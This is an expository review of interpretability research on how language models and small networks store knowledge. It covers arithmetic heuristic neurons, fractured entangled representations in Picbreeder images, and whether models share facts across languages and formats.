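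The model uses the feature for 6 plus 9 widely, although it covers only a small piece of addition. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which should date from 1995, counting from the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence of economical storage on a small scale, because the model uses one entry in a table of single-digit sums for several unrelated tasks.

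Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures a small part of the mechanism. The swap from 1995 to 1998 supports the path for the last digit in the original model, but it gives little evidence about what else the model may have been doing.

### One bag for symbols, words and code

If a model had separate heuristics for "226 – 68 =", the same problem in a story and the same problem in Python, it would store its arithmetic three times. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models do this. They found the most important neurons for each format, then looked for neurons on all three lists.

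The lists shared the largest proportion of neurons among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, provided the team kept enough of them. Multiplication and division required more. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number at random.

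The models still did better in some formats than in others. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9 percent of multiplications written as code but 65.3 percent of those in word problems. To find out why, the team took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

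Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails in one format because shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because it uses a separate circuit. However, the copied activity comes from a run on the same two numbers, so it may carry the correct answer across. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because they wouldn't carry the answer. Copying activity from a solved problem with different numbers would be more informative. If the model then gave that problem's answer, the transfer would be moving answers instead of restoring a calculation. The study's design includes such transfers, but the recovery rates above are for matching numbers.

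The shared neurons also don't always do the same job in each format. On average across the four operations, only 30.6 percent of them belonged to the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. This measure is strict because one neuron can belong to several types, and a looser measure of agreement between two formats averaged 0.75 out of 1. The results are still strong evidence against a separate bag of heuristics for each format in the later layers. They don't show whether the model has separate machinery for reading each format, because the team left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

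### Heuristics alongside an exact method

Evidence that a model uses heuristics doesn't necessarily rule out an exact method. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. A cruder method combines the hint that 110 is the larger number with the conflicting hint that a metre is the larger unit.

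Across seven models, accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were almost equal, which is where the hints from the number and the unit tend to conflict. For nearly equal metric lengths, the true difference explained only 2 percent of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other, while two simple comparisons, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 percent. The researchers could also steer the model's answers more reliably by altering its internal activity along directions for these two comparisons than along directions for the converted quantities.

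This is good evidence that the hints strongly influence the answer. But Sasaki and colleagues warn in an appendix that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that their methods can't rule out exact computation. They compare how well a few proposed explanations fit, so an exact calculation could contribute to the answer even if the hints explain most of the variation. A small Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units correctly there, though for easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

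The same caution applies to Nikankin and colleagues' result, which concerns answers a model produces in a single token, without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes out its steps can follow the school method one digit at a time and use its heuristics only for the small calculations within it.

### Redundant, economical or neither

By a rough count of bits, the bag of heuristics takes longer to describe than a rule for addition but less than a list of answers. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a total below 1,000, and a list of their answers takes about 5 million bits. If each of the 3,200 heuristics for addition takes 50 bits to describe, the whole bag takes 160,000 bits, which is about a thirtieth of the list but hundreds of times the length of a short program for addition. The estimate covers only the patterns, not the thousands of weights that implement each one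 or any corrections for the model's mistakes.

Each individual heuristic is economical because it serves many problems. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, and Naganna and colleagues' results suggest that many such neurons also serve several formats. If Nikankin and colleagues are right, the model lacks a single procedure that would make the separate patterns unnecessary.

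The answers, however, can be redundant. In the example with four heuristics, the answer remains 158 if any one of them is removed. An answer that led by only half a point might change, so answers from the same bag of heuristics can differ in how redundant they are. Nikankin and colleagues found that most answers survive the loss of one heuristic type, which suggests that leads large enough to withstand such a loss are common in Llama3-8B. The 29-point fall in accuracy shows that many answers lack such a lead.

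## Fractured and unified representations

The bag of heuristics could be peculiar to arithmetic, or it could reflect how trained models generally store knowledge. Kumar and colleagues argue for the broader reading in a May 2025 paper. They hypothesize that networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tend to develop fractured entangled representations. They oppose what they call representational optimism, the view that good representations develop on their own as models get more data and computing power.

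The name of the hypothesis refers to two separate faults. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in a different context, where one would have been enough. If a network counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, it stores counting redundantly, but the apple mechanism won't take over if the brick mechanism fails.

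A representation is entangled if changing one concept also changes others that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons for hair colour also alter the foliage in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between them.

Four invented networks show how the faults can occur separately. Each draws a face with eyes 4 pixels wide and a mouth 6 pixels wide, and the letters stand for its weights.

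| Representation | Left eye | Right eye | Mouth | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified and factored | a | a | b | a = 4, b = 6 |
| Fractured only | a | b | c | a = 4, b = 4, c = 6 |
| Entangled only | a + b | a + b | a − b | a = 5, b = −1 |
| Fractured and entangled | a + b | c | b + c | a = 2, b = 2, c = 4 |

The four networks produce identical faces until someone changes a weight. Raising *a* widens both eyes in the unified factored network, but only the left eye in the network that is fractured but not entangled. In the network that is entangled but not fractured, it widens both eyes and the mouth. In the network that is both fractured and entangled, no single weight widens both eyes.

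The fractured networks need three weights and the others need two, so counting weights detects fracture here but not entanglement. Kumar and colleagues similarly point out that, in compression, the shortest description of one skull needn't include a separate control for the jaw, because a single picture doesn't show that jaws move.

### A skull from Picbreeder

It helps to judge a representation against a better one, but researchers rarely have one. Kumar and colleagues found some on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made copies of the chosen networks, changing their weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users could publish their favourites for others to continue breeding. The site set no target, and one line of descent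 happened to produce a picture of a skull.

The experiment compared that skull with a copy made by gradient descent:

1. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's colour. Its neurons use several functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve of the horizontal position has the same value on both sides of the middle line, so a single neuron can make a whole picture symmetric.
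2. The team rewrote the evolved network, whose wiring was irregular, as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. Gradient descent had failed to reproduce the skull with the original wiring in all three attempts.
3. They gave the layered network new random weights and trained it on all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps, until its picture matched the evolved skull.
4. They drew a picture for every hidden neuron in both networks by recording its activation at each pixel.
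5. They varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the skull.

In the evolved network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the image doesn't become symmetric until the output layer, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

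The weights differ in the same way. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. According to the paper, no weight in the trained copy produces a meaningful change. The authors chose which sweeps to print, trying to show each network at its best, but they also released the complete set.

They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side without affecting anything else. In the trained copy, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem. Training standard ReLU networks on the three pictures also produced disorderly neurons.

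Because the two skulls match, the contrast between the networks is easier to interpret than most such comparisons. A difference in accuracy can't explain it, and neither can a lack of capacity, because the evolved network has the same architecture as the one trained by gradient descent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. In this case, observing means looking at the picture and intervening means changing a weight.

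Kumar and colleagues argue that the sweeps matter because learning, like a sweep, changes weights. If small changes to a skull network's weights give other plausible skulls, further training should find new faces easily. This prediction is reasonable, but they infer it from the sweeps and don't test it by training both networks on a new picture.

### Looking for a hidden order

The trained skull might be orderly in a way that isn't visible in single neurons or weights. In the table's entangled network, raising *a* and *b* by half a unit each widens both eyes by one pixel and leaves the mouth unchanged. A researcher who changes one weight at a time would miss this separate control for the eyes.

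Kumar and colleagues looked for such an order with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Pictures of these directions looked slightly more organized than pictures of the neurons, but still much less organized than those from the evolved network. Principal components are only one of infinitely many alternative coordinate systems, so the team also changed groups of weights together in random directions. This is equivalent to sweeping a single weight in a randomly chosen coordinate system. The evolved network's skull stayed symmetric and changed in recognizable ways, while the trained network's skull became distorted.

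Changing the weights in random directions is a good test for fracture. In the two unfractured networks in the table, both eyes have the same formula, so no change to the weights can make them differ, whereas almost any random change makes them differ in the two fractured networks. If the trained skull network had the same structure as the evolved one in a less obvious form, random changes should have left the skull's symmetry largely intact.

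Random changes are a poor test for entanglement, though. Even in the unified factored network, one usually alters both *a* and *b*, so the eyes and the mouth change together. The evidence for entanglement comes mainly from the single-weight sweeps, which depend on the choice of coordinates. The experiment therefore supports the fracture half of the hypothesis better than the entanglement half.

### What Picbreeder's users selected

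The evolved networks had an advantage in the sweeps. Picbreeder's users chose among slightly altered copies of earlier networks. If most alterations to a network had turned its picture into noise, users would have had little reason to continue with it, so the process favoured networks that change in recognizable ways. Sweeping a weight alters a network in nearly the same way. Training rewarded the other network only for matching the picture.

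Kumar and colleagues don't dispute this, and see selection for adaptability as part of the explanation. They also say that gradient descent need not always produce fracture, and suspect that pursuing one fixed target causes it. Their best evidence is an experiment published in 2011 by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without human users. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Evolution alone therefore doesn't explain why the Picbreeder networks are economical, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

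This leaves open what the users contributed. They may have mattered because they had no target, liked symmetry, or could recognize a promising shape. Sheppard and colleagues mention a 2026 project by Earle and colleagues that recreates Picbreeder with AI agents as the users. Examining the internals of the networks those agents evolve could help distinguish between these explanations.

The order in which features are discovered may matter too. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, before anything resembled a face, and later features were built on it. The trained copy was fitted directly to the finished skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. While its general arithmetic is still unreliable, a model might develop separate arithmetic for calculus problems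 and never merge the two. One could test this by training identical models on the same texts in different orders and comparing their mechanisms.

### From skulls to language models

The argument that large models have the same problem can be set out in five steps:

1. Two networks can give the same output for every input even though one stores a regularity once and the other stores it in pieces.
2. Gradient descent towards a single fixed target tends to produce the network that stores it in pieces.
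3. Developers train language models by gradient descent towards a fixed target, which is to predict text.
4. Language models therefore probably contain fractured entangled representations, however well they perform.
5. These representations make a model worse at generalizing from sparse data, at inventing variations and at learning new things.

The first step is well established, and Braun and colleagues' result on duplicated neurons also supports it. The evidence for the second step is limited to three pictures and small networks. Extending the argument to language models is the weakest part, because a language model's task differs from drawing a skull in ways that affect how the model stores regularities.

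A skull network has only two halves to represent, so storing them separately takes little extra capacity. A language model has to handle the same regularity in too many contexts to keep a separate mechanism for each. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so no training set can cover them all, and that a procedure for combining parts is much simpler than a memorized list. These points give some reason to expect some unification in large models, but they don't guarantee that training will find the procedure.

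Kumar and colleagues consider what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and suggest that it might eventually switch to a unified representation, perhaps through a process like grokking. Their main reply to this possibility is that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where they most want models to have good ideas. The reply is fair, but it narrows the hypothesis, which now only requires language models to be fractured where their training data are thin.

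The architecture also differs. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so some reuse is built in. Kumar and colleagues think a mixture-of-experts design could help by keeping unrelated functions apart, or hurt by making several experts learn the same principle separately.

Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

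These failures show that a procedure doesn't work everywhere, but not that the model has two procedures. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama models could fail at a sum in one format even though they used many of the same neurons as in a format where they succeeded. The two replacement tasks also aren't quite equivalent, because changing "I" to "You" in "I am coming" makes "am" ungrammatical, so the instruction to leave the other words alone conflicts with grammar. A list of numbers creates no such conflict. Kumar and colleagues take the unwanted change from "am" to "are" as a hint of entanglement, but a model with separate mechanisms for following the instruction and for grammar could make the same mistake if it gave grammar too much weight.

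Examples like these also go out of date. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly, whatever the objects. Kumar and colleagues reply that the model may have unified its arithmetic or may only have covered more cases, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces perfect output despite being fractured inside. This is correct, but it means that right answers aren't evidence against the hypothesis. Wrong answers therefore can't be strong evidence for it unless something inside the model connects them to fracture.

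Kumar and colleagues also cite the heuristics that other researchers found inside models for Othello and arithmetic. These fit the idea of a rule broken into pieces, although many of the arithmetic neurons serve several formats. If Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main job holds up, it is some evidence against entanglement but not against fracture, since several neurons can share a job.

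### Depth and wiring

If the evolved solution fits into the layered network, gradient descent may be able to find something like it under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for those conditions in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, using the same three pictures. They first kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomized its other weights and retrained it. Some neurons became symmetric, but the result depended heavily on the training settings.

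They then removed neurons from a densely connected skull network using what they call similarity-based pruning. The method compares the activity of the neurons in each layer across all pixels. When a neuron and its closest match are so alike that their similarity exceeds a threshold, the method deletes one of the two at random. The network then trains further before the next round. Pruning reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, about 6 percent of the original, and the remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry.

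The improvement depended on which connections remained, not just on how many. At about 1,400 weights, the new method already produced visible order, while three standard pruning methods (Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner) did not.

The orderly mechanism may have been there from the start, hidden among redundant copies, or further training may have built it once pruning had removed the alternatives. The second explanation is possible because the method deletes many neurons that are far from being copies, and the network trains again after each round. In a layer with 20 active neurons, the similarity threshold for deletion is only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. Inspecting the surviving neurons after pruning but before any retraining would help to decide between the two explanations.

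Depth was just as important. The skull network became orderly with 12 layers, but not with 11 or 13, and each picture had its own best depth. Do and colleagues found that pictures that compress poorly as image files tend to need more layers, and they used this to predict the best depth to within six layers. This narrows the search, but a network can fail if it is even one layer off.

To measure order, the team changed each nonzero weight slightly and had a vision-language model compare the pictures before and after. The score is the share of weights that pass this comparison. The three standard pruning methods scored 0 on every picture, while similarity-based pruning always scored above 0 and scored higher with optimizers that reached a lower loss.

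It is less clear what the score measures, because the main text and the appendix define it differently. In the main text, a weight passes if the skull is still recognizable after the change. In the prompt printed in the appendix, a "yes" means that the change is meaningful, which is nearly the opposite. Redundancy would raise the score under the main text's definition, because a weight with a spare copy can change without harm. Under the appendix's wording, a high score would mean that many weights act as recognizable controls, which is closer to what the evolved skull showed. The pictures of the neurons also support the ranking of the methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the differences in score.

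Do and colleagues also offer a theory of why orderly solutions are hard to find. Among all the weight settings that fit a picture, they argue, the orderly ones become a smaller share as the network grows beyond the size it needs. If the picture has P parts and the network has L layers of W neurons, their formula for the largest possible share is

W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1)))

For two parts, two layers and four neurons per layer, this gives 12/16, or 0.75. The paper's list of predictions gives 0.047 for the same case, which is 12/256 and follows from an earlier line of the proof. Both figures are below 1, yet the paper claims that the share approaches 1 at the ideal size, leaving gradient descent nothing else to find. The general idea may still be right despite these inconsistencies, since orderly solutions were most common at the predicted width in a simulation with simple stripe patterns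 and ten training runs for each network size. But the formula isn't a sound basis for estimates about other networks.

The result most relevant to larger models is that pruning produced no visible order when Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple. They suggest that pictures with different ideal depths force a shared network to repeat similar steps in several layers. A language model could have the same problem, since it has to do far more than three things. However, a skull and an apple have little in common that a network could reuse, so the result doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' question about many skulls. The team also tested only plain layered networks, not transformers, so the ideal depth for a language model, if there is one, is unknown.

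### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom are also authors of the original hypothesis, leave the architecture alone and change the loss. They train a second network, called a unified factored organizer or UFO, alongside the main one. The organizer is an autoencoder, which squeezes a pattern of the main network's activity into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The main network is penalized for whatever the organizer gets wrong:

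total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

The strength of the penalty, λ, starts at zero and rises gradually so that the main network can begin learning its task first. The team rescales the activity before the organizer receives it, because the main network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its activations smaller. They also train the organizer only on the activity it already rebuilds best. If it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to change them.

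In one version, the organizer receives a single neuron's activity across many inputs, which for a butterfly network is that neuron's picture. In the other, it receives a whole layer's activity for one input.

Both versions could produce butterfly networks with more symmetric neurons than ordinary training, though the results varied with the random starting weights. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. With the neuron-by-neuron version, many neurons had regular but redundant pictures. The penalty on irregular activity doesn't discourage such copies, because ten neurons with the same simple picture are as easy to rebuild as one, so regular activity isn't a sign of economical storage.

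A second experiment measured how quickly a two-layer transformer learns to divide modulo 97. There are 9,312 problems, and the model trained on half of them. The team ran each method eight times and counted the training steps until the model answered at least 99 percent of the other half correctly.

| Training method | Median steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
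| Weight decay and organizer, one MLP neuron at a time | 48,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer, one MLP layer at a time | 31,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer, one attention connection at a time | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer, one layer's attention at a time | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and untrained organizer, one layer's attention at a time | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
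| Neither weight decay nor organizer | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer alone, one attention connection at a time | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The best combination with weight decay needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay the difference was 114-fold, but two of the eight runs did not reach 99 percent within the four-million-step limit. An organizer that received one MLP neuron at a time did even worse without weight decay, and only one run succeeded.

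The untrained organizer kept its random starting weights, so it could not have learned any regularities, yet it still cut the number of steps to about a third. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that forcing activity through a narrow channel makes the transformer treat different problems in a similar way. Learning contributes too, since training the organizer reduced the steps further, from 33,000 to 13,000.

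The step counts leave out the computation used to train and run the organizer, so the saving in computation is smaller than it appears in the table. The team also tuned the organizers by trial and error but kept weight decay at one value, and a different value might have narrowed the gap. Still, the differences are large enough to show that pressure towards regular activity can help a small transformer find a general rule. They don't show whether the finished model contains one copy of that rule or several. Finding out would take ablations like those used to find backup heads.

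The method would need changes to work on a language model. The fastest version reserves a fixed place in the organizer's input for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 divisions but not for all the texts a language model might receive. The version that handles one layer at a time avoids this, but both versions still assume that every input has the same length and that each position always plays the same role.

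Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether current language models have unified representations. Other researchers have found regular shapes in models' activity for counting, colours and the days of the week, which suggests good representations of those topics. But a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3 percent when prompts changed in ways that didn't affect their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have nearly unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones where data are sparse.

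The regular shapes are weaker evidence for unity than they may seem because, like the butterfly neurons, they could be redundant. A model could arrange the days of the week in a neat circle for English and another, equally neat, for French. To find out whether there is one circle or two, researchers would have to change the circle used for English and see whether the model's French answers change too.

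## One fact stored separately by language, format or direction

A model that represents the weekdays as one circle for English and another for French has learned the same thing twice. Howe and Wingate (2026) call this compartmentalization in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. A compartmentalized model treats several presentations of the same content, such as two languages, as partly or wholly separate things to learn. In the worst case, it builds a full representation for each presentation and learns it only from that presentation's share of the training text, while the copies compete for the model's limited weights.

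### One text in eight vocabularies

Real languages differ in grammar, script and subject matter, so Howe and Wingate made artificial ones that differ only in their token numbers. Their tokenizer had 16,384 tokens. They made a second "language" by adding 16,384 to every token's number, and repeated the step to create up to eight languages. If "apple" is token 500 in the first vocabulary, it is token 16,884 in the second. Every vocabulary encodes the same kind of English web text, but an untrained model has no information that tokens 500 and 16,884 mean the same thing.

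They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters on text divided equally among the vocabularies. Models trained with more vocabularies learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. With eight vocabularies, a model of 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss as with one. If the model had learned each vocabulary entirely separately, it could have needed eight times as many steps, since each vocabulary had only an eighth of the text. The smaller slowdown may mean that the model shared something between vocabularies, or just that each training step included more text than the model could fully use.

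The final loss is more informative about redundancy, because the models had far more text than their size called for. In a model of 14.7 million parameters, the loss levelled off at 3.93 with one vocabulary, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four, apparently because the copies took up capacity. When Howe and Wingate filled a second vocabulary with random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as it did alone. When they filled it with Russian, the model learned English less well. The capacity therefore goes to structure that the model can learn rather than to the extra tokens themselves.

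### A shared solution that training misses

The models could have shared what they learned across vocabularies. In one experiment, Howe and Wingate gave each token, such as "apple", the same starting vector in every vocabulary and let training change each copy separately. The model learned as quickly as one with a single vocabulary and reached the same loss. In another, they copied the token vectors of a trained single-vocabulary model into new vocabularies. After only 2 percent more training steps, the model did equally well in all of them.

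These results prove that some setting of the weights serves every vocabulary without penalty. Gradient descent can reach such a setting from a helpful starting point but doesn't reach it from an ordinary random one. Similarly, the evolved skull fitted into the layered network, although training didn't produce it.

Showing a model translations may not be enough to remedy this. Howe and Wingate presented the same passage twice in a row, in two different vocabularies, and the models soon translated almost perfectly. But with most numbers of vocabularies, their loss on ordinary text didn't improve. This is probably because translation here needs only a table matching each token with its counterpart, which a model can add without merging its separate representations.

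The translations did help with eight vocabularies, but in the model with about a billion parameters they had to make up half of the training data. Strong weight decay lowered the threshold to six vocabularies in a small model. Another method rewards the model for giving the same text similar activity in two vocabularies. It closed about 84 percent of the gap in loss with eight vocabularies and none of it with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for this pattern. Perhaps eight copies take up so much of a small model's capacity that merging them helps.

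A model can also reach the single-vocabulary loss without sharing all its facts across languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as what a made-up company sells, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. Their score measures how useful it is to train on a fact in another language, relative to training on it in the language of the question. At 100 percent the two are equally useful, and at 0 percent training in the other language doesn't help at all.

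The score for two copies of English with separate token numbers was −2.6 percent, which is within noise of zero. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better. Giving twin tokens identical starting vectors raised the score to 78.6 percent, but training then moved those vectors apart and restored some of the separation.

Real languages gave similar results. The score for English and Arabic was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 percent in one with 7 billion. Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the smaller model's score to 12.6 percent, while a shuffled dictionary gave 3.0 percent. Shared tokens help mainly when they mean the same thing in both languages. Most of the gap remained, so separate tokens are not the only obstacle between real languages.

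### Two formats competing for room

The same content can also come in two formats within one language. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and trained 35-million-parameter models on facts about them, such as birthplaces and employers, written as short biographies, as questions with answers, or as both. The table shows how many facts the models could recall when completing a biography.

| Training text | Recall |
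|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8 percent |
| Both formats, in separate vocabularies | 51.5 percent |
| Both formats, in one shared vocabulary | 18.8 percent |

Adding questions to the training data lowered biography recall by 32 points with separate vocabularies and by 65 with a shared one, although the facts were the same. If a model stored each fact once and used it for both formats, recall should have fallen little. Too little repetition is an unlikely cause, because the biography-only model was trained on each fact 5,780 times. All the models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so the easier question format seems to have used the capacity it needed, leaving only the remainder for the biographies.

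Separate vocabularies probably did less harm because they kept the two formats from interfering with each other. They also gave the model more token vectors, which may account for part of the difference. The competition doesn't prove that the model stored two full copies, because learning 15,000 new routes to existing entries would also use capacity.

### Separate entries or one entry out of reach

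That ambiguity affects every case in larger models. Suppose a model gives the right answer in English and a wrong one in Hindi. It may have only an English entry for the fact, or it may have one entry for both languages that it fails to retrieve when asked in Hindi. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, treats a fact as probably missing only if a model gets it wrong in both English and the original language. This separates missing facts from inaccessible ones but doesn't show how the model stores the inaccessible ones, which three experiments could help determine.

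| Experiment | Separate entries | One shared entry |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the weights behind a correct English answer | A correct Hindi answer survives. | The Hindi answer fails too. |
| Add a general signal that contains no facts | Missing Hindi answers stay missing. | Some missing Hindi answers appear. |
| Teach the model in Hindi a fact it knows in English | It needs as many examples as for a new fact. | It needs fewer examples. |

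Gaber and colleagues' experiment comes close to the case in the third row. Reading a fact in English hardly reduced the number of times a model had to read it in Arabic to learn it, as we would expect if the model stored a separate entry for each language. But the facts were about invented names, and a model that doesn't connect a name's Arabic and English spellings can't use a shared entry either.

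### Facts known in only one language

*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with about 7 billion parameters on facts in 13 languages. On average, the models got 42.5 percent of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6 percent in their best language and 11.8 percent in a typical one.

Ifergan and colleagues then used knowledge editing, which changes a few weights to replace one fact with another. They made a model give a false answer in one language and checked whether it gave the same false answer in other languages. The false answer spread most between languages with the same script. For some pairs of languages with different scripts, the model had often given the same original answers in both, yet an edit in one seldom carried over to the other. They concluded that consistent answers across languages don't imply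 a shared representation.

This looks like the experiment in the first row of the table, but an edit may not touch the original entry at all. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, warn that the layer where an edit is written need not be the layer where the fact is stored. They studied editing methods that make an MLP add a new vector whenever it receives the activity that the English name produces. The Hindi name produces different activity, so only a fraction of the new vector arrives:

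change in Hindi = α × change written for English

In Llama-3.1-8B, α reached about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. The vector also points largely in the wrong direction for the other language's answer. An English edit can therefore leave the Hindi answer unchanged even if both languages originally used one entry, because the edit leaves that entry in place and overrides it only for English. A better test would be to use activation patching to find the parts of the model that the English answer depends on, ablate them, and then ask the question in Hindi.

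*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests facts that a model has probably read in only one language. Its questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, come from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages. When the best models of early 2025 answered a question correctly in the original language, they also answered it correctly in the other languages about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 62.3 to 70.0 percent when the prompt named the original language, and to 75.8 percent when it also gave the article's title in that language.

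The name of a language contains almost no information about who dubs Brad Pitt, so the first improvement suggests that some answers were stored but hard to retrieve. The title may contain more information. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found a related effect in models that reason before they answer. A difference in script predicted failure better than a difference in language or language family, and giving the important names in their original script helped most with questions that crossed scripts. The models may often fail because they don't recognize the name, in which case the fact need not be stored separately for each language.

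Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most of these errors are noise. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, an organization with an article only in Hindi, was established. A model with no access to the fact in other languages should guess wildly in them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years scattered around the correct one, 1992. On the *ECLeKTic* questions, averaging the ten answers made responses in the original language and in other languages indistinguishable in about 90 percent of cases.

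That figure is generous because it averages answers from eleven languages, which can hide one language in which the model lacks the fact. Noisy answers also don't prove that there is a single entry, since a weak second entry, learned from a few mentions in another language, would also give answers that scatter around the truth. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that shares no knowledge between languages.

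The best evidence that languages share a single stored fact comes from the experiment in the second row. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, converted the activity at each layer of Llama-3.2-3B into token scores to see which answer the model favoured at that layer. When the model correctly answered a question in Japanese, the English answer usually appeared first, in the middle layers, and the Japanese one replaced it near the end. In about a fifth of the wrong answers, the correct English word appeared but the model never translated it.

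Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activity on translation prompts, subtracted its average activity on factual prompts, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. The model then translated 68 percent of its correct intermediate answers, up from 40 percent. A second vector strengthened the earlier step that retrieves the answer. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across the languages. The same two vectors were used for every fact, so they couldn't have supplied the answers, which must already have been in the weights.

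Training can also strengthen the last step. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres", and reports that rewarding consistent answers across languages reduced such failures. But in most of the errors that Lu and colleagues examined, no correct English answer appeared at any layer, so some of those facts may have been missing altogether.

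Controlling the training text removes some of this uncertainty. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every Persian mention of the people and things in the test. The resulting model scored 39.9 percent in Persian on facts from its English training, compared with 27.5 percent for the English model without the Persian training. Some knowledge therefore transferred between the languages, though most didn't. This is more transfer than Gaber and colleagues found, perhaps because the model was already well trained in English when its Persian training began.

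### Shared and language-specific parts

A model may share only some steps of recalling a fact across languages. According to *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), the representations of the subject and the relation, such as "France" and "capital of", are largely independent of language, while the step that extracts the answer is specific to the language. In experiments that transplanted activity, the vector at a prompt's last token encoded both the relation and the output language, and a vector formed in one language still worked on a subject written in another.

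*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that facts about cities depend on similar layers whatever the language of the prompt. This is compatible with storing each fact once, but the same layer could also hold separate copies for different languages. Naganna and colleagues' finding that many arithmetic neurons are used for symbols, words and code is closer to evidence of reuse.

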